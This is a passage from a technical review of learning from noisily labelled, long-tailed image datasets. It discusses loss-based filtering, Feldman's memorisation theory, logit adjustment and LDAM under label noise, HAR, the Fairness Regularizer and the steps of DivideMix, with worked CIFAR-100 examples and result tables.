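The 22 images wrongly labeled as the smallest class come from many classes, so their number alone does not determine what the network learns. Of the 500 images in the largest class, 400 have the correct label and only about one has the label of the smallest class. A network that could already tell the two classes apart would learn to ignore that one image. But four correctly labeled images are usually too few to learn what distinguishes a class, so the network associates the label partly with features of the 22 wrong ones.

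The damage is probably greater when all the wrong images come from one class, because they then look alike. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example of asymmetric noise, the smallest class kept 40 correct images and received 1,000 from the largest. Lu and colleagues use the term purity for the share of a label's images that belong to the most common true class. Purity is 96% here, but the most common true class is the wrong one. Lu and colleagues point out that the wrong images in such a class can be more typical of the label than the correct ones, and that the network then gives both groups very similar predictions.

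Hong and colleagues measured lower accuracy on small classes with uniform flips than Chen and colleagues did with tail-to-head flips, which gives rough support for this explanation. At an imbalance ratio of 10 and 40% noise, both kinds of flip remove 20 of the 50 images from the smallest CIFAR-100 class, but only uniform flips add wrong images to it, about 79. However, the two papers may group the small classes differently. A cleaner test would train the same network on each set of labels, then train it again after deleting only the wrong images from the small classes.

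### Tail images under a head label

Chen and colleagues describe what happens when a picture of a duck is labelled "dog". At first, the network recognises the duck, so the loss for the label "dog" is high. The next training step therefore strengthens the features in the picture that the network associates with dogs. On the next pass through the data, the same picture produces more dog features and fewer duck features. Over many steps, the network learns to classify ducks as dogs.

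Wrong labels can damage a class of any size, but a large class has many more correct images to offset them. Images wrongly labeled as a head class can still harm it. Chen and colleagues argue that these images blur the class's features, and under their tail-to-head label flips, most of the labels in the largest class can be wrong.

Their evidence for the duck-and-dog process is indirect. They added a training step that suppresses features linked to classes an image probably does not belong to. With 40% tail-to-head noise and a true imbalance ratio of 10, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 41.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 59.4% to 77.2% on CIFAR-10. The gain fits their account, but it does not show how much of the lost accuracy was due to tail images labeled as head classes.

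### Common patterns before exceptions

Networks tend to learn patterns that many images share before they fit exceptions. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces this finding to experiments by Arpit and colleagues in 2017, in which networks first learned simple patterns from correctly labelled data and fitted wrong labels later. The small-loss rule follows from this finding, since a label that the network fits early is probably correct.

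*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports that multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, learned the true classes before they fitted the wrong labels. After five epochs (passes through the training set), the networks predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled samples at a noise rate of 20%, and for 83% at a rate of 80%. They began to fit the wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12 and had fitted at least 96% of them by epoch 200. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6.

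Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic problems fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Correct labels probably have an early advantage in image datasets because pictures of one class share visible features that a network learns quickly, whereas the rule behind an arithmetic problem takes much longer to find.

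In a long-tailed dataset, most of the shared features belong to head classes. The formula for the push on each score shows how this affects the start of training. If the network gives all $C$ classes the same probability at first, the total push on the score of class $k$ from all $n$ images is

$$\tilde n_k-\frac{n}{C},$$

where $\tilde n_k$ is the observed size of the class. The average class in the CIFAR-100 example has about 108 images. The push is therefore +313 for the largest class, with 421 labels, and −82 for the smallest, with 26. Until the network can distinguish the classes, it raises the scores of large classes for every picture, including pictures of tail classes.

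Correctly and wrongly labeled tail images then both have a high loss, because the network gives little probability to their labels. Wei and colleagues plotted the training losses of a head class and a tail class on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% noise, and found that the loss could not separate correctly from wrongly labeled images in the tail class. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification*, found a large overlap at the same ratio with only 20% noise. In a similar plot by Lu and colleagues, the loss separated the two groups much better in the other classes than in the tail class.

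In the histograms in the paper by Yi and colleagues, images labelled "cat", a head class, have losses from about 2.6 to 3.8, and those labelled "hedgehog", a tail class, have losses from about 3.6 to 4.2. Images correctly and wrongly labelled "hedgehog" have nearly the same losses. A single cut-off at 3.6 would reject practically every image labelled "hedgehog", including the correctly labelled ones.

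Replacing the loss with another measure does not help if that measure also uses only the probability of the given label. Lu and colleagues prove this for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which some filters use to measure how far a prediction is from the label. Suppose the network gives the label a probability of 1% for a mislabeled image and 2% for a correctly labeled one. By their bound, the two divergences differ by at most 3.3% of the measure's full range.

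Experiments clearly show the overlap, at least for artificial label flips on CIFAR-10. It is a problem mainly for methods that decide early in training which labels to trust, because plain training continues until the network has fitted most of the labels, right and wrong.

### Memorising rare images

Fitting exceptions late in training may seem harmful, since wrong labels are exceptions. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a network has to do it to recognise rare things. The paper defines the memorisation of a training image $x_i$ with the label $y_i$ as

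$$\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training with } x_i]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training without } x_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained network. If the network gives the image its label 95% of the time after training on it and 5% of the time otherwise, the value is 0.9. The other images then say almost nothing about this label.

Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset of $n$ images will contain many of them exactly once. Feldman assumes that a network cannot reliably predict a subpopulation's label before training on an example of it. If a subpopulation appears only once, the network can therefore learn its label only from that image.

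The benefit of memorising that image's label depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the subpopulation makes up about one in $n$ of all pictures, memorising the label lowers the error on new pictures by about $1/n$. If it is much rarer, the network gains almost nothing. A single image does not show which case applies, so the network has to memorise both kinds of image to get the benefit of the first.

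Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{number of single images not fitted}).$$

The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 images and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the images are the only ones from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a network that fails to fit the images that are alone in their subpopulation has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

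The argument also applies to wrong labels, and it leads to different advice for the two ways they harm a tail class. If a mislabelled image belongs to a subpopulation with many other images, a model can learn the correct label from those images, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm. Most of the 22 mislabelled images in the smallest CIFAR-100 class are probably of this kind, because they come from larger classes. The best policy would be to memorise the 4 correct labels and ignore the 22 wrong ones, but the two groups' losses overlap, so loss alone can't fully separate them.

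A tail image with a head label is different because there may be no similar image with the correct label. Feldman shows that the network should memorise such an image's label if that label is more likely to be right than any other. If the label is wrong, memorising it will make the network put similar images in the head class. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, adds that useful rare images and mislabelled ones can have equally high memorisation values.

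A class can contain several of Feldman's subpopulations. The few images of a tail class probably all belong to rare subpopulations, but a head class also has rare ones, such as tractors on city streets.

### The influence experiment

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. This avoided removing one image at a time and retraining, which would have taken millions of training runs. Comparing the networks this way also shows how much a training image influences the prediction for a test image.

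"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) reports 1,015 pairs of CIFAR-100 training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and its inclusion in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involve 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had such an influence.

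Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images in these pairs and retrained the network 100 times. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Some drop was expected, since they chose the training images for their influence on these test images, but the benefit of memorising was almost entirely confined to a few similar pictures.

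The images with high memorisation values were a mixture of unusual pictures and mislabelled ones or outliers, as the theory predicts. But some of the benefit comes from flaws in the dataset. Pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the influences were below that level, and most of those pairs looked alike but did not come from the same series.

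Feldman and Zhang also found that networks do most of their memorising before the last layer. When they kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained only the last one on random subsets, 38 CIFAR-100 images had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network. Retraining only the last layer would therefore probably not undo the effect of wrong labels on the earlier layers.

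*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of their features. Neither Feldman's model nor the CIFAR-100 experiment covers a web dataset where a third of the labels are wrong. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors may lower accuracy when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

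### What it costs to suppress memorisation

Many methods for handling label noise aim to stop the network from memorising mislabelled images. If a method cannot tell these from rare images with correct labels, it also stops the network from learning the rare images, which make up most of a tail class.

Feldman calculates how much a learner's error rises when its memorisation value cannot exceed 0.5. One group of data has 50,000 images from 5,000 subpopulations, and another has the same number of subpopulations but only 10,000 images. The limit raises the error by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 points in the smaller one. If the two groups form one dataset, the limit still raises the error more than twice as much in the smaller group. The calculation assumes ten classes, correct labels and no way to guess the label of one subpopulation from the others.

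Research on privacy supports the same conclusion. Differentially private training limits how much any single image can change the network by shrinking large updates and adding random noise to the updates. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a small two-layer network, this training leads to a much higher error on unusual images than on the data as a whole. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, support this result. The unusual images are rare within their class, whatever the size of the class.

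Wei and colleagues tested early-learning regularization on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed dataset, with label noise. The method keeps a network close to the predictions it made early in training, which lean towards head classes when the data are long-tailed. It was less accurate than plain training, at 26.6% against 28.2% with 20% noise and 17.3% against 17.8% with 50% noise. When they retrained the last layer on equal numbers of images per class, the method was more accurate, at 35.2% against 34.2% with 20% noise. Its weakness before retraining may therefore lie mostly in the class scores rather than in the features.

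Yi and colleagues tested a normalised loss meant to keep the network from fitting wrong labels too closely. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on their two datasets with real label errors.

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Plain training | Normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food101-NLT | 20 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| Food101-NLT | 100 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Animal10-NLT | 20 | 66.1 | 48.2 |
| Animal10-NLT | 100 | 53.0 | 22.1 |

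The normalised loss raised average accuracy on Food101-NLT but greatly lowered it on Animal10-NLT, where the drop grew with the imbalance ratio. Animal10-NLT probably has fewer wrong labels, so there was less to gain from ignoring them. The drop would be expected to grow if the method kept the network from learning tail images, but averages over all classes do not show which classes lost accuracy.

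Suppressing memorisation can also raise overall accuracy. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested a memorisation penalty on ImageNet with 10% label noise. With the penalty, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong training labels but almost as many of the correct ones, and test accuracy peaked at the penalty strength where this difference was clearest. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so this result does not rule out lower accuracy on tail classes.

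### Attributes and hard noise

A mislabelled image can also escape notice because it shares an attribute with the class it is labelled as. Yi and colleagues explain this with essentially the same factorisation that Tang and colleagues used for correctly labelled data. It multiplies a class-feature factor, an attribute factor and the class's share of the images. Only the class-feature factor indicates whether a label fits the image. In the CIFAR-100 example, before any labels are flipped, the share is about 4.6% for the largest class and 0.05% for the smallest.

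Yi and colleagues call a label error easy noise if the attribute factor and the class's share do not interfere with detecting it, for example when all classes have the same size and attributes are unrelated to class. The network's probability for the label then depends on the class features, so a mislabeled image is easy to spot. They call an error hard noise when those factors make it difficult to detect, because a low probability may then mean a wrong label, a rare attribute or a rare class. "Hard" refers to detection, not to the damage done to plain training, where web errors did less harm than random flips.

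Their example is a porcupine labeled "hedgehog", with the body as a class feature and the spines as an attribute. Suppose the network would give "hedgehog" a probability of 1% from the porcupine's body alone. If spines are visible in 90% of hedgehog pictures but only 9% of all pictures with a similar body, seeing them makes the label ten times as likely and raises the probability to 10%. A real hedgehog wrapped in a towel might have a probability of 5% from its body alone. Spines are hidden in 10% of hedgehog pictures but 91% of all pictures with a similar body, so the probability falls to about 0.55%.

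The loss is then 2.3 for the porcupine and 5.2 for the real hedgehog, so a method that selects images with a low loss would keep the porcupine and reject the hedgehog. Yi and colleagues argue that this happens more in tail classes because the images in a small class cover few contexts, so the network cannot learn which features define the class.

The factorisation follows from Bayes' theorem, so it holds for any way of dividing an image's features into two groups. The assumption that class features and attributes separate cleanly is disputable. Most people would recognise a hedgehog by its spines, and if spines count as a class feature, the porcupine picture simply resembles the class. The formula also describes probabilities under the true labels, while the network learns from the given ones. If 22 of the 26 images with a tail label are mislabelled, the network's estimate of the class-feature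 factor is unreliable too.

The experiments of Tang and colleagues, and later work on their benchmarks, support the attribute factor for correctly labelled images, since accuracy was much lower on images with rare attributes even when all classes were the same size. The evidence with label noise is less direct. Yi and colleagues trained their own method on three differently sampled versions of ImageNet-NLT and tried to make the network rely on features that worked in all three. Distorting the images differently in each version, to vary the attributes more, raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.1 points across the six combinations of noise type and rate. The distortions also added variety to the tail images that the sampling repeated, which could explain the gain without hard noise playing a role. A more direct test would compare the losses of mislabelled images that share a tail class's typical attribute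 with the losses of those that lack it.

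## Rebalancing the classes when some labels are wrong

Resampling, loss reweighting, margin losses and logit adjustment are four common ways to raise accuracy on tail classes. All four depend on how many images carry each label, and none checks whether a label is right. An image wrongly given a tail-class label therefore gets the same extra influence as a correctly labelled one, and the class sizes used for the correction may be wrong too.

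The examples below use the long-tailed CIFAR-100 from earlier, with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 20% uniform label flips. Its largest class has 400 correct images and 21 wrong ones, and its smallest has 4 correct and 22 wrong.

### How the four methods favour tail classes

**Resampling** changes how often training uses each image. With class-balanced resampling, every class supplies the same number of images per pass through the data, here about 108. Each image labelled as the smallest class is then used about four times per pass, and each image labelled as the largest class about once in four passes. The smallest class's 22 mislabelled images fill about 92 of its 108 places. Over the whole dataset, the share of wrong labels used in training rises from 20% to about 39%, because the noisiest classes now count as much as the cleanest. If mislabelled images are assigned to classes in proportion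 to class size, the share stays near 20%.

**Loss reweighting** uses every image equally often but multiplies its loss by a weight, typically one divided by the number of images with its label. An image labelled as the smallest class then counts 16 times as much as one labelled as the largest, even if its label is wrong.

Both methods have weaknesses even when the labels are correct. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, point out that weights matter little once a network fits every training label, since a loss of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, found that networks learned worse features when either method was used from the start of training. Their solution, deferred reweighting, starts with equal weights and adds the class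 weights only after reducing the size of the training steps.

**Margin losses** require the network to be more certain about tail images. An image's margin is the score of its label minus the highest other score. Cao, Wei and colleagues derive the best margins for two classes from a bound on the balanced error, which is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}},$$

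where $\gamma_j$ is the smallest margin in class $j$ and $n_j$ is the class size. Moving the boundary between the classes increases one margin and reduces the other by the same amount. The bound is lowest when each margin is proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$. Their loss, LDAM, extends this to many classes by subtracting $\Delta_j = K/n_j^{1/4}$ from the score of the image's label during training, where $K$ is a constant that the user tunes. The network has to make up the difference, so it works harder to fit a tail label. The derivation assumes that the network classifies every training image as labelled, which with wrong labels means fitting the errors as well.

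**Logit adjustment** builds on the rule for balanced accuracy given earlier, which divides each class's probability by the class's share of the images. Scores behave like logarithms of probabilities, so dividing by the share $\pi_k$ amounts to subtracting $\log \pi_k$ from the score. Menon and colleagues do this in two ways. The post-hoc version trains the network as usual and then chooses the class with the highest value of $z_k(x)-\tau\log\pi_k$, where $\tau$ sets the strength and is often 1. The other version adds the logarithm to each score during training:

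$$\ell(x,\tilde y)=-\log\frac{e^{z_{\tilde y}(x)+\tau\log\pi_{\tilde y}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{z_k(x)+\tau\log\pi_k}}.$$

The added term already accounts for how common each class is, so the network does not have to raise the scores of head classes itself. The network classifies new images using the scores without the term.

Suppose the network gives the largest and smallest classes equal scores for an image and every other class a negligible one. In plain training, either label would have a probability of 0.5 and get a push of 0.5 on its score. With the adjusted loss and the observed class sizes, the label "smallest class" has a probability of 26/(26 + 421), or 0.06, and gets a push of 0.94, while the label "largest class" gets a push of 0.06. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) derives more generally that, of two images with the same score for their label,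 the tail image gets the larger push. The post-hoc version leaves training unchanged, but it raises the smallest class's score for every new image, even if the network learned that class mostly from pictures of other things.

Menon and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising the adjusted loss also minimises the balanced error. As *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes, this result requires each class's images to have the same distribution in training and testing. Wrong labels break that condition, especially in a class where 22 of 26 images are mislabelled.

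Combining rebalancing methods can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested resampling and logit adjustment, together with its own method of varying image backgrounds, on a long-tailed CIFAR-100 with correct labels and an imbalance ratio of 100. Logit adjustment gave 47.2% accuracy overall and 26.1% on the few group. Adding resampling raised accuracy on the few group to 31.4%, but lowered it from 62.4% to 48.7% on the many group and to 45.0% overall.

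### Class frequencies from wrong labels

In the example, the offset between the largest and smallest classes is $\log 100$, or 4.6, when computed from the true class sizes. The observed sizes, 421 and 26, give $\log 16$, or 2.8, so the correction is too weak.

When a picture must show either the largest or the smallest class, a classifier gets the best balanced accuracy by answering "smallest" whenever that class's chance is above about 1%. The offset from the observed sizes raises this threshold to about 6%, whether the network has learned the true class probabilities or those of the noisy labels. The classifier therefore wrongly answers "largest" for a picture with a 3% chance of showing the smallest class. The other methods also weaken, with the ratio of the weights falling from 100 to 16 and the ratio of the LDAM margins from 3.2 to 2.0.

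Tail-to-head flips cause the opposite error, making the correction too strong. In the earlier example with a true imbalance ratio of 10 and 40% noise, the observed ratio is 40, so the offset is 3.7 instead of 2.3.

Computing the offsets from the numbers of correct images found in a class-by-class audit, here 400 and 4, restores the ratio of 100, but the 22 wrong images remain in the smallest class.

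Class counts may not give the ideal offset even when every label is right. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) found that the class shares implied by a reference model's predictions were lower than the class frequencies for head classes and higher for tail classes. *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) learns the offset from the network's features instead of counting labels, and its accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR is competitive with that of standard logit adjustment. In a simplified analysis, however, the learned offset grows roughly with the logarithm of the class's image count, so wrong labels would probably distort it too.

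### Whether logit adjustment still helps

Published results conflict on whether logit adjustment helps when labels are noisy. Yi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 it beat plain training by 3.0 points at 10% noise. Its advantage shrank with each increase in noise, and at 50% it did 1.2 points worse than plain training. They do not state the imbalance ratio for this comparison. On ImageNet-NLT, where the wrong images come from the web, logit adjustment gained 4.6, 4.3 and 5.0 points at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

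In *Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues test the error design directly by training the same methods on data with uniform label flips and on data with flips in proportion to class size. The table shows the accuracy of logit adjustment minus that of plain training, in percentage points.

| Dataset and noise rate | Kind of flip | Ratio 10 | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 |
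|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | In proportion to class size | +2.3 | +7.3 | +8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | Uniform | −0.2 | −2.6 | −11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | In proportion to class size | +2.9 | +4.0 | +4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | Uniform | −10.1 | −19.1 | −9.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | In proportion to class size | +1.3 | +1.7 | +2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | Uniform | +0.5 | −1.7 | −3.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | In proportion to class size | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
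| CIFAR-100, 50% | Uniform | −1.1 | −4.1 | +4.5 |

Logit adjustment helped in all 12 settings where labels flipped in proportion to class size and hurt in 10 of the 12 where they flipped uniformly. One of the two exceptions, a gain of 4.5, occurred because plain training reached only 4.76% there, far below its 16.70% at a ratio of 50. Some entries also look like copying errors, since plain training on CIFAR-100 with 20% noise has identical accuracies under both kinds of flip at ratios of 10 and 100. The CIFAR-10 results do not have this problem and show the larger differences.

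The weak offset alone can't explain these losses. An offset of 2.8 instead of 4.6 still moves decisions in the right direction, so accuracy should be between that of plain training and that of the ideal correction. Accuracy can drop below plain training only if the model scores tail classes poorly, which is likely when most images with a tail label show something else. Raising the tail label's score then makes the model assign it to images of head classes.

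With 20% noise, a higher imbalance ratio made the gains from rebalancing larger under one kind of label flip and the losses larger under the other, so a high ratio does not by itself make rebalancing harmful. On Yi and colleagues' two datasets with real label errors, raising the ratio from 20 to 100 increased logit adjustment's gain from 5.6 to 7.6 points on Food101-NLT and from 3.0 to 8.9 points on Animal10-NLT.

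Rebalancing generally helps less when more labels are wrong, but it can still help. On ImageNet-LT, Wei, Shi and colleagues measured gains from logit adjustment of 5.9 points at 20% noise and 4.9 points at 50%. With randomly flipped labels on ImageNet-NLT, the gain fell from 5.5 points at 10% noise to 3.1 at 30%. These labels were flipped before the class sizes were cut, so the tail classes were no noisier than the head classes.

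LDAM with deferred reweighting follows a similar pattern. In experiments by Wei, Shi and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 100, it beat plain training by 4.1 points with correct labels, 6.1 with 20% noise and only 1.0 with 50%. On CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 10 and 50% noise, LDAM alone was 3.0 points worse than plain training in best accuracy during training but 10.7 points better in final accuracy, because plain training lost much of its accuracy late in training and LDAM did not.

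The results for tail-to-head noise are harder to explain. On CIFAR-100 with a true imbalance ratio of 10 and 10% noise, Chen, Li and colleagues measured 36.1% accuracy with logit adjustment and 48.3% with plain training. They suggest that the method concentrates too much on the tail when noise makes the imbalance look worse. But the observed ratio is only 15, so the offset is 2.7 instead of 2.3, a far smaller error than in the uniform-flip example. The smallest class also contains no mislabeled images.

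The training set-up is a more likely cause of the deficit than the label errors. If label errors were the cause, the deficit should grow with the noise rate, but on CIFAR-10 it shrank from 10.1 points at 10% noise to 5.3 at 40%, and on CIFAR-100 it stayed between 12 and 16 points. In the same table, a method closely related to logit adjustment beat plain training by 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 10% noise. A run with correct labels would help to identify the cause.

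Chen, Du and colleagues list an unusually high accuracy of 61.4% for logit adjustment on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and 50% noise, against 29.0% for plain training. That is higher than the 56.3% that Wei, Shi and colleagues got from plain training with no wrong labels. The 61.4% figure comes from another paper's experiments and probably includes other techniques.

The share of wrong labels in the tail classes, which an audit can estimate, predicts the effect of rebalancing better than the noise rate of the whole dataset does.

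### Stronger regularisation for rare and uncertain images

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization*, avoid having to decide whether a suspicious tail image is rare or mislabelled. They argue that both kinds of image benefit from stronger regularisation, which here means a penalty that keeps the network from changing its output sharply around an image. Their method, HAR, adds this penalty to the loss of each image $x_i$:

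$$\ell(x_i,\tilde y_i)+\lambda\,\tau_i\,R(x_i),\qquad \tau_i=\frac{I_i^{3/5}}{q_i^{2/5}}.$$

$R(x_i)$ measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the network's internal layers, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, $I_i$ is the uncertainty of the label and $q_i$ is how common such images are. The exponents come from an analysis of a simple problem with one input variable. Cao, Chen and colleagues found that the exact form mattered little as long as the penalty rose with uncertainty and rarity.

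In practice, a first network trains on part of the data, and its error on the held-out images of each class estimates $I_i$. The class size gives $q_i$. A class with a hundredth as many images as another gets 6.3 times the penalty if their errors are equal, and doubling a class's error multiplies its penalty by 1.5.

"Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization" tests HAR on CIFAR-10 after exchanging 40% of the labels between cats and dogs and between trucks and automobiles. It also removes images from these four classes, so that the same classes are both rare and noisy.

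| Method | Noisy, rare classes, ratio 10 | Clean classes, ratio 10 | Noisy, rare classes, ratio 100 | Clean classes, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.9 | 94.4 | 18.9 | 94.2 |
| Equal penalty for all images | 53.9 | 92.1 | 36.7 | 92.4 |
| HAR | 63.5 | 94.3 | 42.4 | 94.0 |

HAR raised accuracy on the damaged classes by 10.6 and 23.5 points and barely lowered it on the others. An equal penalty for all images helped the damaged classes less and lowered accuracy on the clean classes by about 2 points. On the first 50 classes of WebVision, using only its Google images, HAR raised accuracy from 62.5% to 75.5%.

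Other groups found smaller benefits. In experiments by Wei, Shi and colleagues, HAR with deferred reweighting beat plain training by 4 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, but by less than 1 point on CIFAR-100. At a ratio of 50 on CIFAR-100, it did slightly worse than plain training. HAR's estimates may be less useful when errors are spread over all 100 classes, because it can no longer concentrate the penalty on a few bad classes. The estimates are also weak for small classes, which contribute only a few images, many possibly mislabelled, to the data used to measure uncertainty.

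On ImageNet-NLT with 30% random label flips, HAR reached 43.9%, compared with 37.9% for logit adjustment and 34.8% for plain training. With web errors at the same rate, HAR and logit adjustment were almost equal, at 52.1% and 51.9%.

### Logit adjustment with corrected frequencies

Chen, Du and colleagues update the frequencies while they correct the labels. For each image, they mix the given label with the network's own prediction, giving the label more weight if it seems likely to be right. They start with the observed class frequencies $p^*$ and adjust them after every batch:

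$$p^* \leftarrow \alpha\,p^* + (1-\alpha)\times\text{average of the corrected labels in the batch}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ smooths the estimate across batches. The loss is the logit-adjusted loss, with $p^*$ instead of the observed frequencies and the corrected labels instead of the given ones.

On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% label noise, the full method reached 86.7% accuracy. Without logit adjustment, it reached 73.0%. With the adjustment but with class frequencies fixed at their observed values, it reached only 44.3%, much worse than with no adjustment.

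This result is weaker evidence of harm from wrong frequencies than it appears, because the observed frequencies were not far off. The flips were in proportion to class size, which gives an observed imbalance ratio of about 72 and an offset of 4.3 instead of 4.6. A more likely explanation is that the corrected labels drift away from the fixed frequencies. Logit adjustment makes the network predict tail classes more often, so the corrected labels contain more of them, but a fixed offset keeps favouring these classes by the same amount. Updating the frequencies reduces a class's advantage as its share grows. Consistent with this explanation, Chen, Du and colleagues observed that the corrected labels became more evenly distributed across classes than the true ones.

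The method's results on real label errors are more modest. On Animal-10N and Food-101N, each tested at three imbalance ratios, the method came first in three of the six settings. A competing method that selects trusted images and uses a balanced loss came first in the other three. At a ratio of 100, the method led by 1.6 points on Animal-10N and 0.2 on Food-101N.

### The Fairness Regularizer

Wei, Zhu and colleagues studied which groups of images gain or lose accuracy when a method raises the average. They trained networks to recognise the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and measured accuracy on the five finer classes within each, such as beavers and dolphins among the aquatic mammals. The training set had an imbalance ratio of 100 between these finer classes, and 25.6% of its labels were wrong.

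Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of each label, left accuracy near zero on many groups where plain training scored below 50%, and improved the others. Peer loss, which penalises a network for agreeing with randomly paired labels, had the opposite effect and tended to lower accuracy on groups where plain training scored above 50%. In another experiment, removing one small group from training changed accuracy on the remaining groups more when 20% of the labels were wrong than when all were correct.

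Their Fairness Regularizer adds a penalty for differences between groups:

$$\text{average loss}+\lambda\sum_{i}\left|\bar p_i-\bar p\right|.$$

Here $\bar p_i$ is the average probability the network gives to the labels of the images in group $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all images. Because the given labels may be wrong, Wei, Zhu and colleagues used a pretrained network to group the images by appearance instead, either into as many clusters as there are classes or into two groups, one about five times the size of the other.

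On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 20% uniform label flips, plain training reached 27.0% accuracy. Adding the penalty raised this to 30.8% with two clusters but only to 27.2% with 100. Using 100 clusters leaves little more than one image per cluster in a training batch of 128, which makes the averages unreliable.

The penalty did not fix logit adjustment's low accuracy under uniform flips. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100 and 20% noise, the two-group version raised logit adjustment from 50.3% to 52.4%, still well below the 61.8% of plain training. With flips in proportion to class size, it raised logit adjustment's accuracy by 4.0 points in the same setting but lowered it by 6.1 points on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 10. One weakness is that the penalty compares groups by how well the network agrees with their given labels. If a group has many wrong labels, a good network should agree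 with them less often, but the penalty pushes it to agree more.

On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, the gains were small. Accuracy with plain training rose from 72.7% to 73.0% at the default strength, and results for strengths between 0 and 2 ranged from 72.4% to 73.1% with no steady trend.

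## Removing or correcting wrong labels without emptying the tail classes

Rebalancing leaves wrong labels in the training set and often gives those in tail classes more weight. Other methods look for wrong labels and remove or replace them. Most of these methods use the small-loss rule, which trusts only images with a low loss and can throw out much of a tail class.

### DivideMix step by step

Li, Socher and Hoi introduced DivideMix in 2020, and several later methods modify it. It trains two networks in these steps:

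1. Both networks train on all the given labels for a few epochs, long enough to learn common patterns but not to fit many wrong labels.
2. Each network computes the loss of every training image, and DivideMix fits two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves to these losses, one for the low values and one for the high ones.
3. Images that probably belong to the low-loss curve keep their labels and form the trusted set. The rest form the suspect set, and DivideMix drops their labels.
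4. Each network trains on the split that comes from the other network's losses, so that it does not simply repeat its own mistakes. On suspect images, the networks' predictions take the place of the missing labels.
5. The method splits the data again before the next epoch.

Step 4 uses MixMatch, a technique for training on partly labelled data that blends pairs of images together with their labels. The probability in step 3, for an image with loss $\ell$, is

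$$w(\ell)=\frac{\phi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1)}{\phi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1)+\phi_2\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_2,\sigma_2)},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of a Gaussian curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, $\phi$ is the share of images under that curve, and curve 1 is the low-loss one.

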